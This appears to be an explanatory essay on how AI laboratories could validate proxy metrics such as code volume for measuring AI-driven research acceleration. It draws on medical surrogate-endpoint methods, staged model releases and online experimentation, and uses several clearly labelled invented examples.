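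Withholding tasks can greatly distort the measured saving. Suppose AI would cut the time by 80% on a third of a developer's tasks and by 5% on the rest, and all the tasks take equally long without AI. The true average saving is 30%. If the developer submits only tasks with the 5% saving, METR would measure a saving of only 5%, however carefully it randomised them. Because of this bias, METR considers its figures a likely lower bound and believes the true gain was larger than in early 2025.

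The time measurements had also become less reliable. Developers who ran AI agents often switched to something else while they waited, so it was unclear how much of their time belonged to each task. Some also produced work of different quality with AI, for example by including more tests or documentation.

METR's alternatives include shorter, better-paid experiments and a return to fixed tasks that researchers assign. It also considered having each developer use AI for all tasks or for none. That would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would drive away even more of those who rely on AI and require more participants to detect the same effect.

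### Experiments a laboratory could still run

Most of these difficulties come from asking people to give up AI. A laboratory can avoid that by comparing a new model with the previous one. Few researchers would refuse to keep using the previous model for six weeks.

Staged access is the simplest version. When a new model is ready for internal use, the laboratory randomly chooses which teams get it first and gives it to the others some weeks later. During the gap, it records each team's proxy values and progress. To measure progress, the laboratory could have senior researchers grade the results without knowing which teams had the new model, or it could count the improvements each team contributed to the next training run.

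Randomising teams captures the effects of AI on how people divide their work and choose their projects, but the sample is small. Suppose a laboratory has 40 teams, and their output varies with a standard deviation of 0.4 on a logarithmic scale after adjustment for past output. Giving half of them early access to a new model would give a standard error of about 0.13. To reach the four standard errors that Freedman and colleagues wanted, the model would have to raise output by about 66%. Repeating the experiment over four releases would halve the standard error, so an average gain of 29% would be enough if the effects were similar enough to pool.

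Randomising tasks gives many more observations. A laboratory could write a list of research tasks in advance, such as reproducing a result or finding the cause of a failed training run, and randomly assign each one to the old or the new model. Because the laboratory sets the tasks, staff cannot withhold the ones AI helps with most. But a fixed list misses any benefit from choosing better tasks, so a model that mainly improves research judgement might show almost no effect.

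Both designs must account for spillovers. Gilbert and Hudgens's methods, like most analyses of trials, assume that one participant's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Gilbert and Hudgens argue that this assumption roughly holds for a vaccine trial that enrols only a small part of the population at risk, but in a laboratory experiment the participants are the whole population. If teams with the new model write better shared tools, the other teams benefit too, and the experiment understates the model's effect. If teams with the model use up chips that the others needed, the experiment overstates the effect. Giving each team a fixed computing budget would prevent this overstatement. Varying those budgets at random would also provide some evidence on how far progress depends on labour versus compute, which Greenblatt and Cotra had to guess.

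An experiment that compares model generations measures the gain from one model to the next, whereas Anthropic's threshold refers to the pace without significant help from AI. A laboratory could estimate the total gain by multiplying successive gains together. For example, three generations that each multiplied output by 1.3 would multiply it by about 2.2 in all. But the errors would also accumulate, and the calculation needs a starting point at which AI's contribution was known. METR's 2025 trial offers a rough starting point for experienced programmers working on familiar code, since AI was not yet speeding them up. No comparable trial exists for research.

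The chain may even be a better guide than a fresh comparison with no AI. People who have relied on AI for two years have probably lost some of their old habits and tools, so taking it away would measure the disruption of losing it along with the benefit of the model. The starting point matters less for validating a proxy, because each staged release shows how much the new model changed both code volume and progress. A laboratory that staged every release would collect a new pair of effects every few months.

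## Testing a proxy across many experiments

Medical statisticians can test whether experiments with large effects on a proxy also have large effects on the outcome, without using the proportion explained. A laboratory could apply the same method to the pairs of effects from its staged releases.

### The two-stage model

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, work in two stages. The first stage estimates both effects separately within each experiment i:

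S_ij = μ_Si + α_i Z_ij + ε_Sij

T_ij = μ_Ti + β_i Z_ij + ε_Tij

j is a person, and Z is 1 for people with the new model and 0 for the rest. The μ terms are the averages without the new model, and the ε terms are each person's difference from their group's average. The quantities of interest are α_i, the model's effect on code volume in experiment i, and β_i, its effect on progress.

In the second stage each experiment becomes a single point, (α_i, β_i), and the statistician fits a line through the points:

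β_i = γ₀ + γ₁α_i + u_i

This is the simpler version. The full one also uses the experiment's starting level of the proxy as a predictor. Two measures of quality come out of the model:

- trial-level R² = cov(α, β)² / (var α × var β)
- individual-level R² = cov(ε_S, ε_T)² / (var ε_S × var ε_T)

Trial-level R² is the share of the variation in experiments' effects on the outcome that their effects on the proxy predict. Individual-level R² is the square of the adjusted association between a person's code volume and their progress. Buyse and Molenberghs's team would call a proxy valid only if both are close to 1.

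Their main example compares two chemotherapy regimens for advanced ovarian cancer, with time until the cancer progresses as the proxy and survival as the outcome. They had 1,194 patients but only four trials, too few to fit a line reliably. So they split the two larger trials by hospital, which gave 50 units, and found a trial-level R² of 0.94 and an individual-level R² of 0.89. They also reanalysed the interferon eye trial, for which the single-trial methods had been inconclusive. After splitting it into 36 centres, they found a trial-level R² of 0.69 and an individual-level R² of 0.48, low enough for them to reject the proxy.

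The ovarian figure needs some care because some hospitals contributed as few as two patients. If the treated patients in a tiny hospital happen to be healthier, they do better on both measures regardless of the drug, which moves the hospital's point up and to the right. Chance alone can therefore make the points fall along a line. A model that allows for this error gave almost the same R², 0.95, but with a standard error of 0.10, compared with 0.02 in the simpler model.

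### Why the two levels come apart

In breast cancer, one proxy works at the level of patients but fails at the level of trials. Some patients take drugs before surgery, and sometimes the surgeon then finds no cancer left, which doctors call a pathological complete response. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) recount in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* that patients with this response had less than half the hazard of relapse or death of those without it (a ratio of 0.44). Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, though, a drug's effect on the response rate barely predicted its effect on later relapses or deaths (a trial-level R² of 0.03).

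They give three explanations, two of which are familiar from single experiments. The treatment may act on the outcome directly, or something else, such as milder disease or greater skill, may affect both the proxy and the outcome.

The last explanation is that people react to the proxy. This is less obvious, and they think it is arguably the most important. A doctor who sees an incomplete response prescribes stronger treatment after surgery, which may rescue the patient and erase the difference in survival. Similarly, a research director who sees one team's code output lagging might give that team more chips. Its progress then recovers, and the experiment shows a large effect on code but a small effect on progress, even if code does drive research. Whoever allocates the computing budget in such an experiment should therefore not see the code counts.

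### How cancer proxies have fared

Oncology has tested more surrogates this way than any other field. The early colorectal result below comes from *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008), and the other results come from the 2022 review. Disease-free survival is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, and progression-free survival is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies.

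| Proxy and outcome | Trials (patients) | Trial-level R² | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete response for event-free survival, operable breast cancer | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Disease-free for overall survival, HER2-positive breast cancer | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| Disease-free for overall survival, early colorectal cancer | 10 (10,255) | 0.88 | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Progression-free for overall survival, advanced colorectal cancer, older trials | 10 (1,744) | 0.98 | 0.88 to 1.00 |
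| The same, newer trials | 22 (16,762) | 0.46 | 0.24 to 0.68 |

The last two rows concern the same disease and the same pair of endpoints. In the older trials, patients whose cancer progressed had few effective drugs left to try. Patients in the later trials had several, so their survival depended more on what happened after progression.

The older figure may also have been fragile. The 2008 analysis also found an R² of 0.98 in ten trials of advanced disease, but that result depended heavily on one trial of 150 patients with extreme benefits on both endpoints. Without that trial, R² fell to about 0.55. The investigators found nothing wrong with it and kept it in. They concluded that a convincing validation needs treatments of widely different strength, which is a very demanding requirement.

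Reviews of the whole field are discouraging. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) graded 39 evaluations in colorectal cancer and found a median R² of 0.92 for disease-free survival, 0.55 for progression-free survival and 0.33 for tumour response. *FDA validation of surrogate endpoints in oncology* found that only one of 15 analyses by the American regulator showed a strong correlation between a surrogate and overall survival. Regulators often approve drugs without such evidence. *Strength of Validation for Surrogate End Points* searched for formal analyses of the link with survival and found none for 14 of the 25 accelerated approvals it examined.

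Health technology agencies disagree about how to judge whether a surrogate is good enough. According to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, Germany's agency, IQWiG, rates a surrogate highly reliable if the lower end of the 95% interval for the correlation R is at least 0.85, and invalid if the upper end is at most 0.70. By that rule, the surrogate in early colorectal cancer passes (its lower end is 0.87), complete response fails, and the surrogate in HER2-positive breast cancer falls in between. *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* reports that no other such agency sets a numeric threshold. British guidance holds that a cut-off may be unnecessary and that agencies should judge the prediction and its uncertainty. The British approach seems more useful for a trigger, because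 a company has to decide what a particular reading of the proxy implies.

### The surrogate threshold effect

Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) found R² hard to interpret, so in *Surrogate threshold effect* they based a measure on that idea. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the proxy that predicts a non-zero effect on the outcome. To find it, one draws 95% prediction limits around the fitted line, between which a new experiment's result should fall 19 times out of 20. The threshold is where the lower limit crosses zero.

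In early colorectal cancer the threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.93, so a drug that cuts the hazard of relapse or death by at least 7% should also lengthen survival. In advanced disease the required reduction was 14%, or 23% with the one influential trial excluded. A new trial only estimates a drug's effect on the proxy, so the whole confidence interval for the hazard ratio should fall below the threshold.

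The same procedure works for AI proxies, at least in theory. In each of eight hypothetical experiments, researchers give some teams a new model and compare them with teams that lack it. Effects are in base-2 logarithms, so 1 means a doubling and 2 means a fourfold rise.

| Experiment | Effect on code | As a multiple | Effect on pace | As a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.10 | 1.07 |
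| 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.05 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.30 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 0.60 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 8 | 0.45 | 1.37 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 11.3 | 0.80 | 1.74 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 16 | 0.65 | 1.57 |

The best line has a slope of 0.20 and an intercept of −0.05, so each doubling of code goes with a pace about 15% faster. R² is 0.82, which looks respectable beside the cancer results, although with eight points its own 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.97. The prediction limits at a code effect of x are

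−0.05 + 0.20x ± 2.45 × 0.122 × √(1 + 1/8 + (x − 2.25)²/10.5)

where 0.122 is the typical scatter around the line, 2.45 is the multiplier for a 95% range with so few points, and 2.25 is the average code effect. The last term under the root widens the limits as x moves away from the data.

A trigger needs more than the threshold effect, because a company wants to know whether the pace has doubled, not just whether it has risen. The same limits therefore have to give two further levels: a rule-out level, below which even the upper limit falls short of a doubling, and a rule-in level, above which even the lower limit exceeds a doubling.

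| Rise in code | Predicted pace | 95% range | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times | 1.25 times | 1.0 to 1.6 | Surrogate threshold effect: some speed-up |
| 8 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 to 1.8 | Doubling ruled out |
| 12 times | 1.6 times | 1.2 to 2.0 | Rule-out level |
| 45 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 to 2.8 | Undecided |
| 380 times | 3.2 times | 2.0 to 5.0 | Rule-in level |

A proxy with an R² of 0.82 therefore leaves the question open for any rise in code between about 12-fold and 380-fold. The upper figure is unreliable anyway, because the largest effect in the data was 16-fold and there is no evidence that the line stays straight beyond that. If the scatter stayed the same, even an unlimited number of experiments would only narrow the range to between about 17-fold and 87-fold, because code volume doesn't predict all the differences between experiments.

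Anthropic has also published multiples of 8 and 45 for its own code output, but such a line could not show what pace those correspond to, even if the data were real. Anthropic's multiples compare one period with another, whereas each point here compares teams with and without a model. The line also gives the pace of a team, not of a whole laboratory.

The sketch also treats the eight pairs of effects as exact. Bujkiewicz's group rules out plain regression of this kind for that reason and recommends models that account for the error in both effects and the correlation between those errors. With 40 teams whose output varies as much as in the staged-access example, the estimated effect on pace has a standard error of about 0.18 on this scale, which is more than the entire scatter in the invented data. Eight real experiments of that size would show much more scatter even if code were a perfect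 proxy.

Errors can also make a proxy look better than it is. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of specialists from online platforms, describes a simple check for this. An analyst takes old experiments, reshuffles who counts as treated so that no true effect remains, and plots the estimated effects on the proxy against those on the outcome. If the two measures correlate among individuals, the plot will still show a strong relationship, all of it due to shared error. A laboratory could run this check on its first staged release.

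A single experiment can't invalidate a proxy either. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated screening trials with a valid surrogate and found, on average, a 76% chance of detecting an effect on the surrogate and a 37% chance of detecting one on deaths. Many trials will therefore detect an effect on a good proxy but not on the outcome.

### Where replicates could come from

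Cancer researchers get their data points from trials run by many sponsors over many years. An AI laboratory could look for them across its teams, its successive models, or its competitors.

Splitting one staged release by team, as the ovarian cancer data were split by hospital, gives the most data points soonest. But the teams share one model, one codebase and one pool of chips, so anything unusual about that release affects them all. If the errors of any two teams correlate at 0.2, then 40 teams provide as much information about the model's average effect as 40 / (1 + 39 × 0.2), or between four and five, independent teams. Comparing teams can show whether those that gained the most code also gained the most progress from this model, but not whether the same line relating code to progress will fit the next model.

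Successive models vary the strength of the treatment, which is the variation the colorectal investigators asked for. But a laboratory with four major releases a year would need two years to collect eight data points. By then the early points would come from tools nobody uses, and each model would have helped to build the next. Stronger models also tend to be better at everything, including judgement. If judgement drives progress and code volume rises alongside it, code volume will predict progress well until someone releases a model that writes far more code with no better judgement.

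The trigger concerns entire laboratories, and there are perhaps half a dozen at the frontier. They hire one another's staff, read the same papers and buy much the same chips. None of them can withhold AI from a random half of the industry.

Having few trials can also make the model hard to fit. When Buyse and Molenberghs's team simulated their full model with 50 trials, the fitting procedure converged at least 98% of the time. With ten trials, it converged 82% of the time, or 44% when the trials differed little from one another. In their later colorectal paper, they add that the method may work only if the treatments have an effect. Two trials of a drug with no overall benefit had shown hardly any correlation between effects.

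Pooling results across laboratories would help more than any refinement of the statistics. If five laboratories each staged four releases a year and recorded code and progress in the same way, they would have 20 data points in a year. The points would not be fully independent, but they would span different codebases and management. *Looking Beyond Overall Survival*, the American Association for Cancer Research's account of a workshop it held with the FDA, lists what a proper pooled analysis requires: individual data, trials with negative as well as positive results, and consistent timing of measurements. Negative results would be the hardest to obtain, since a laboratory has little reason to publish a release that made no difference.

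### Series that rise together

Few experiments are available, and historical trends are a poor substitute for them. Code per engineer, time horizons, spending on chips and capability scores have all risen for years, so any two of them will correlate strongly, but that correlation is almost no evidence that one is a good proxy for the other.

Suppose two quantities S and T each grow exponentially, so that their logarithms are straight lines in time t:

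ln S = a + bt and ln T = c + dt

Solving the first equation for t and substituting it into the second gives

ln T = (c − ad/b) + (d/b) ln S

The relationship is exact (R² = 1) whatever S and T are. The slope d/b is just the ratio of the two growth rates.

Two unrelated quantities that both grow can correlate strongly even when their growth is irregular. Suppose the logarithm of a laboratory's code output rises by 0.7 and 0.3 in alternate quarters, while the logarithm of an unrelated company's customer count rises by 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 in a repeating cycle. After eight quarterly changes, the two logarithms have an R² of 0.98, well above the 0.82 of the invented experiments, even though their quarterly changes have a correlation of exactly zero. A longer history makes the R² even more misleading, because the shared upward drift grows while the fluctuations around it stay the same size.

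For research acceleration, the outcome is the pace of capability progress, which is the slope of the index rather than its level. If code doubles every quarter while the index rises by the same number of points each quarter as it always has, the logarithm of code correlates perfectly with the index even though the pace has not changed. The fit would therefore be perfect even if the extra code had done nothing to speed up research.

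The standard remedy is differencing, which means correlating the changes from one period to the next instead of the levels. It removes a steady shared trend, as the example shows, but several problems survive it:

- A common cause that arrives suddenly, such as a large delivery of chips, raises both series in the same quarter and leaves the changes correlated.
- Code written this quarter may improve a model that appears three quarters later. Pairing changes from the same quarter would miss a real link, and trying several delays uses up a short series quickly.
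- Differencing magnifies noise. If each measurement is off by 0.2, each change is off by about 0.28, while the signal that remains is only the variation in growth.
- If both series are accelerating, their changes trend upwards as well, and the false correlation comes back.

A break test looks for a change in a series' trend. It fits one trend line to the whole series, then separate lines before and after some date, and checks whether the two lines fit better than the single line by more than chance would explain. If code growth jumped in one quarter and the index steepened two quarters later, that would be better evidence than any number of years of parallel growth. Some date will always look like a turning point, so an analyst who searches the data for one must use a stricter standard.

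Break tests are slow, however. Suppose an index used to rise by 1 point a month, a new model arrives every two months, and each score typically differs from the trend by about 2 points. If the pace doubles, four models spanning six months put the new slope only about 2.2 standard errors above the old one, even if the old slope is known exactly. Six models spanning ten months put it 4.2 above. Break tests also can't identify what caused a break, and a new training method that arrived in the same quarter would explain it equally well. Each break is a single event, so a laboratory with one break has one replicate, however many data points lie on either side.

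### Combining proxies in a surrogate index

If no single proxy captures the whole effect, several together might come closer. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang turned this thought into a method called the surrogate index. It first uses historical data, with no experiment in it, to predict the long-term outcome from a set of short-term measures and people's starting characteristics:

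index = average of T, given S₁, S₂, … S_k and X

It then calculates the index for everyone in a short experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the treated group's average index minus the control group's.

They tried it on a job-training programme in California with long follow-up. Using only participants' employment over the first year and a half, they could estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the long-term data. The estimate is more precise because the index discards the part of later employment that early employment can't predict, most of which is noise for this purpose.

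*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind the method. Treatment in the experiment must be as good as random. The proxies must jointly satisfy Prentice's full-capture condition, which means that once we know the proxies, knowing the treatment doesn't help predict the outcome. The relationship between proxies and outcome must also be the same in the historical data as in the experiment. Adding proxies makes the second assumption easier to believe, but it does less to address hidden common causes of the proxies and the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows how these causes lead the index to overstate long-term effects. For example, if strong researchers in the historical data both write more code and make more discoveries, the index would overstate how much writing more code increases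 discoveries.

Commercial tests have had mixed results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) checked an index against 18 months of customer revenue and found no detectable difference between the two estimates of the treatment effect after the first month. Sigerson and Cunningham's workshop report cites a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, where several observational methods gave biased estimates of the long-term effect of more advertising, sometimes with the wrong sign.

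The third assumption looks the weakest for a laboratory. To build an index of code volume, experiments run and staff ratings, the laboratory would fit the weights on years when people wrote the code, then apply them to a year when models write most of it. The assumption is safer for job-training data, because being in work meant much the same thing throughout. A laboratory could use only the past twelve months of data, but few long-term outcomes from that period would be known yet. The index's confidence interval would still be narrow, because it reflects sampling error and not the chance that an assumption is false.

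### How technology companies choose proxy metrics

Online platforms, unlike AI laboratories, have records of enough experiments to test a proxy. The largest run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 randomised experiments a year, mostly on small product changes. They care about how many people will still be using the service in six months, but most of their experiments end within weeks. For commercial reasons, they have therefore worked on finding early measures that predict long-term use.

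*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares conclusions drawn from 14 days of Netflix data with those drawn from 63 days, across 1,098 test arms. The two sets of conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but the 14-day index identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the 63-day data showed to be clear improvements. Overall agreement can be high simply because most changes have little effect and neither measure detects one. An alarm for research acceleration has to be judged by the share of real cases it detects, and missing a fifth to a third of them would be a poor record.

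Google's researchers asked which proxy to use in the first place. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true long-term effect:

quality = r / √(1 + noise/signal)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and the outcome. Noise is the variance of the measurement error in one experiment, and signal is the variance of the true proxy effects across experiments. Suppose careful grading of research results has r = 0.9 but a noise-to-signal ratio of 3, while code volume has r = 0.6 and a ratio of 0.25. Code volume scores higher in a small experiment, 0.54 to 0.45, but grading scores higher in one ten times larger, 0.79 to 0.59. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment, and a laboratory with few teams may do better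 with a crude count than with a more faithful measure it can't estimate precisely. Tripuraneni's group fitted this framework to 307 past tests from a recommendation system. The framework assumes that a new experiment comes from the same population as the old ones, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

Netflix also chose past tests that were similar to the ones it planned to run. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company used 123 such tests to compare a new combined metric with the old one. The new metric performed better, and Netflix had computed it for 257 tests by the time the paper was written.

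The workshop brought together 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities, and one of the report's lead authors, Tom Cunningham, works at METR. Participants thought effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run, but they could name cases. When Facebook stopped demoting clickbait for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month and lower after two years. Participants expected a proxy to work only among experiments of the same kind. A metric learned from changes to notifications, for example, could be badly misleading about changes to ranking. They also warned that long experiments are a biased sample, because teams usually stop a test early when the effect is dramatic in either direction.

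Even these companies are limited by how many long-running experiments they have. Estimating an index purely from experiments requires at least one such experiment per component, and many platforms have too few. A laboratory with eight staged releases could in principle fit eight weights, but it would have no releases left to check them with, so one or two proxies is a realistic limit.

Participants also agreed that elaborate indices often predict an outcome no better than a short-run measure of the same outcome. For example, a researcher can use activity over seven days to predict activity over six months. The closest equivalent in AI research would be progress on small training runs. A laboratory could track the monthly gain in compute efficiency on a small model and compare it with the monthly gain before AI helped much. It would then have to show that gains on small models carry over to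 large ones, which it could check every time it trained a full-size model.

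## Checking how a tested proxy can still mislead

All the tests so far use past experiments, in which someone measured both the proxy and the outcome. But a laboratory relies on a proxy when nobody has measured the outcome yet. By then the models, the teams and people's reasons for producing the number may all have changed.

### The surrogate paradox

The extra code in METR's developer trial may have been a case of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the proxy but worsens the outcome. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* and showed that it can occur even when the treatment's entire effect on the outcome passes through the proxy. They required that improving the proxy cause the outcome to improve, not merely that the two be associated.

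VanderWeele described three routes to the paradox in 2013. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* restates them as questions to ask about any proxy:

- Might the treatment harm the outcome directly? Coding agents could write useful code but take up chips that researchers need for experiments. If the code adds 0.5 to the pace and the missing experiments subtract 0.8, the pace falls by 0.3 while code volume rises.
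- Might confounding explain why the proxy and the outcome go together? Differences in skill could produce the link even if extra code slightly slows any given team, because somebody has to maintain it. AI that adds code without adding skill would then slow the team down.
- Might the treatment change the proxy mainly in people for whom the proxy does little good?

An invented laboratory with 100 teams illustrates the last route, which is the least intuitive. Sixty teams maintain a large shared codebase, where each extra unit of code adds review and repair work. The other 40 run experiments and need more code than they have.

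| Teams | Code that AI adds | Effect of each unit on pace | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 maintaining the codebase | +10 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| 40 running experiments | +1 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Average of all 100 | +6.4 | +0.06 | −0.48 |

On average AI raises code, and on average code raises the pace, yet AI lowers the pace. Multiplying the two averages would predict a gain of about 0.38. That prediction leaves out a term:

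average change in pace = (average rise in code) × (average effect per unit) + covariance

The covariance here is −0.86 because AI adds most of the code where code does harm. It would be positive if AI added the most code where code helps most. A laboratory can check for this problem by breaking down the results of each staged release by type of team. If the teams with the largest gains in code have the smallest gains in progress, the overall average is not safe to use.

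The opposite case is more worrying for a safety trigger. Suppose a better model removes 10 units of redundant code from each of the 60 teams and 1 unit from each of the 40. Average code falls by 6.4 units while the average pace rises by 0.48, so an alarm based on code volume would not go off during a real acceleration.

Splitting the results by team only works if the laboratory knows which difference between teams matters. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeats an invented example from Chen, Geng and Jia about a drug for irregular heartbeats, in which the proxy is a corrected heartbeat and 70% of patients have a trait that nobody has measured. Among these patients, the drug raises the share with a corrected heartbeat from 2% to 99%, but the correction barely affects survival (99% with it, 98% without). Among the other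 30%, the drug lowers that share from 98% to 79%, and no one survives without the correction. Overall, the drug improves the proxy by 62 percentage points and the proxy improves survival by 30 points, yet the drug lowers survival by 5 points.

### Conditions that exclude the paradox

Three conditions are together enough to exclude the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) states them for a general treatment. With Z for AI access, S for code volume and T for progress, they are:

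1. Within each group, teams with more code are more likely to make good progress: P(T > t | S = s, Z) rises with s.
2. AI shifts the whole distribution of code upwards, not just its average: P(S > s | Z = 1) ≥ P(S > s | Z = 0) for every s.
3. Among teams with the same amount of code, those with AI do at least as well: P(T > t | S = s, Z = 1) ≥ P(T > t | S = s, Z = 0).

The proof takes two steps. Start with the teams that have AI, and average their chance of good progress over the amounts of code they write:

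P(T > t | Z = 1) = ∫ P(T > t | s, Z = 1) f(s | Z = 1) ds

≥ ∫ P(T > t | s, Z = 0) f(s | Z = 1) ds

≥ ∫ P(T > t | s, Z = 0) f(s | Z = 0) ds = P(T > t | Z = 0)

Condition 3 gives the first inequality. The second follows from conditions 1 and 2, because AI moves teams towards amounts of code that are associated with better progress.

The pace fell in the invented laboratory, so at least one condition must fail. Suppose every team started with 10 units of code and a pace of 5. With AI, 60 teams have 20 units and a pace of 4, while 40 have 11 units and a pace of 5.3. Among teams with AI, more code goes with a slower pace, which breaks condition 1.

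The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a proxy that violates one may still be safe. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) points out a more basic limitation. Researchers can check the conditions only in a study that measured the outcome, and such a study already shows whether the paradox occurred. They need to know whether it will occur in the next study, where they have only the proxy.

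Yin and colleagues worked out when the data can rule out the paradox in that situation. They assumed that a yes-or-no proxy carries the treatment's whole effect and that an earlier study measured the outcome without the new treatment. The proxy's average effect on the outcome must then exceed a positive threshold that depends on the data. In the heartbeat example, the effect is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.37, so the paradox remains possible.

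Yin and colleagues also applied their standard to a real case, using blood pressure as a proxy for death within ten years among people with diabetes. To meet the standard, normal blood pressure would have to raise the chance of survival by more than 0.69, but their rough estimate of its effect was 0.0135. They conclude that trials of blood pressure drugs should also record deaths. Since blood pressure is among the best-validated proxies in medicine and still misses this standard by a factor of about fifty, no proxy for AI research is likely to meet it.

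A more practical approach is to estimate how likely a reversal is. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, start from the curve that relates the proxy to the outcome in an old study. They generate hundreds of altered curves, apply each one to the proxy values in the new study, and calculate the share that imply a negative effect on the outcome. In two HIV trials, with CD4 count as the proxy and viral load as the outcome, the share was 1.4%. That figure depends on how far they let the curves stray from the original, which they cannot determine from a single old study. When they allowed larger deviations, the risk was no longer low.

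Researchers who have several old studies can use the differences between them to estimate the size of the deviations. Hsiao and Parast did this with schizophrenia trials, treating each psychiatrist's patients as a separate study. Their method put the probability of the paradox at 0.15 for one psychiatrist whose patients had shown it and at 0.02 for another whose patients had not. The standard errors were 0.35 and 0.31, so the difference could easily be chance, though Hsiao and Parast take it as a sign that the method can tell the cases apart. They had 26 earlier "studies", more than any AI laboratory will have for years. A laboratory could still use the approach to see how much the link between code and progress would have to change before its conclusion reversed.

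### Torcetrapib and the move to a new treatment

The link between proxy and outcome is most likely to change when the treatment is new. For example, the cholesterol drug torcetrapib improved patients' cholesterol levels but increased their risk of death.

Doctors had good evidence about LDL, the cholesterol that contributes to blocked arteries. According to *Randomized Evaluation of the Effects of Anacetrapib through Lipid-modification (REVEAL)*, lowering LDL by about 40 mg/dL for four to five years cuts coronary events and strokes by about a fifth. Most of that evidence came from statins, but adding ezetimibe, which works differently, reduced the risk further. The evidence on HDL, often called good cholesterol, was much weaker. People with more HDL have fewer coronary events, but drugs that raise it had given mixed results or none.

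Torcetrapib improved both HDL and LDL cholesterol in the ILLUMINATE trial, in which 15,067 patients took a statin either alone or with torcetrapib. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* reports that HDL rose by 72% on the drug, from 49 to 83 mg/dL. According to *Unravelling HDL*, LDL fell by almost 25% compared with placebo, but the rate of cardiovascular events rose by 25%. The investigators had planned to follow patients for about four and a half years but stopped after a median of 550 days. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports that by then torcetrapib had raised the share of patients with a cardiovascular event by 1.2 percentage points and the share who died by 0.4 points.

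The failure of LDL is more instructive because large trials had supported it as a proxy. Before the trial, doctors adjusted each patient's statin dose to bring LDL below 100 mg/dL, so a 25% cut meant a drop of at most about 25 mg/dL. Based on the statin results, a drop that size should eventually have prevented up to 13% of events.

Torcetrapib probably caused harm through another mechanism. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* describes an earlier trial with 900 patients in which the drug raised systolic blood pressure by 2.8 mm Hg. Other drugs with the same target did not show the whole pattern. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibitors and Cardiovascular Outcomes* reports that dalcetrapib raised HDL by 40% without a clear effect on cardiovascular events.

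Someone who had watched only cholesterol would have missed the rise in blood pressure. *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* later looked for other early signs of harm in blood samples that 494 ILLUMINATE patients had given at the start and after three months. Half of these patients later died or had a serious cardiovascular event. An AI laboratory could similarly record what a new model changes besides the proxy, such as the computing power its agents use and the time staff spend checking its work.

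### Whether a new model is a new class of drug

A cautious laboratory could treat each model generation as a new class of drug and repeat its validation with every release. The invented laboratory shows why that might be necessary. Suppose its earlier models added code only in the 40 teams that needed it. Each unit of average code would then have raised the average pace by 0.3, so all the earlier releases would lie on one straight line and trial-level R² would be 1. The next model adds 6.4 units on average, mostly in the other 60 teams. The line predicts a gain of 1.9, but the average pace falls by 0.48. No analysis of the earlier releases would have revealed the problem, because none of those models had added code in the other 60 teams.

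The argument against discarding evidence with each new model is that a laboratory releasing one every three months would never validate a proxy, because it would only ever have one experiment to work with. Medicine doesn't require fresh validation for every drug either. Experts made the case for blood pressure as a proxy by drug class rather than by individual drug, and LDL cholesterol remained a good guide when doctors went from statins to ezetimibe. Successive models from one laboratory also share much of their training and do much the same jobs.

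Ordinary company records probably can't show which view is right. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed developers at one software company through three releases of Claude models and tried to measure each release's effect on output. As a check, the researchers added an imaginary release in a month when nothing had come out, and it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. Developers were using AI more every month, which hid any difference between the models.

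It is better to draw the line where AI stops assisting researchers and starts replacing them. An assisted researcher decides which code to keep and what to do with it. If models take over those decisions as well, a different process turns code into finished work, and we can learn little about it from data on the old one. Some proxies would become meaningless, such as surveys that ask researchers how much more they get done with AI, because those researchers would no longer be doing the work.

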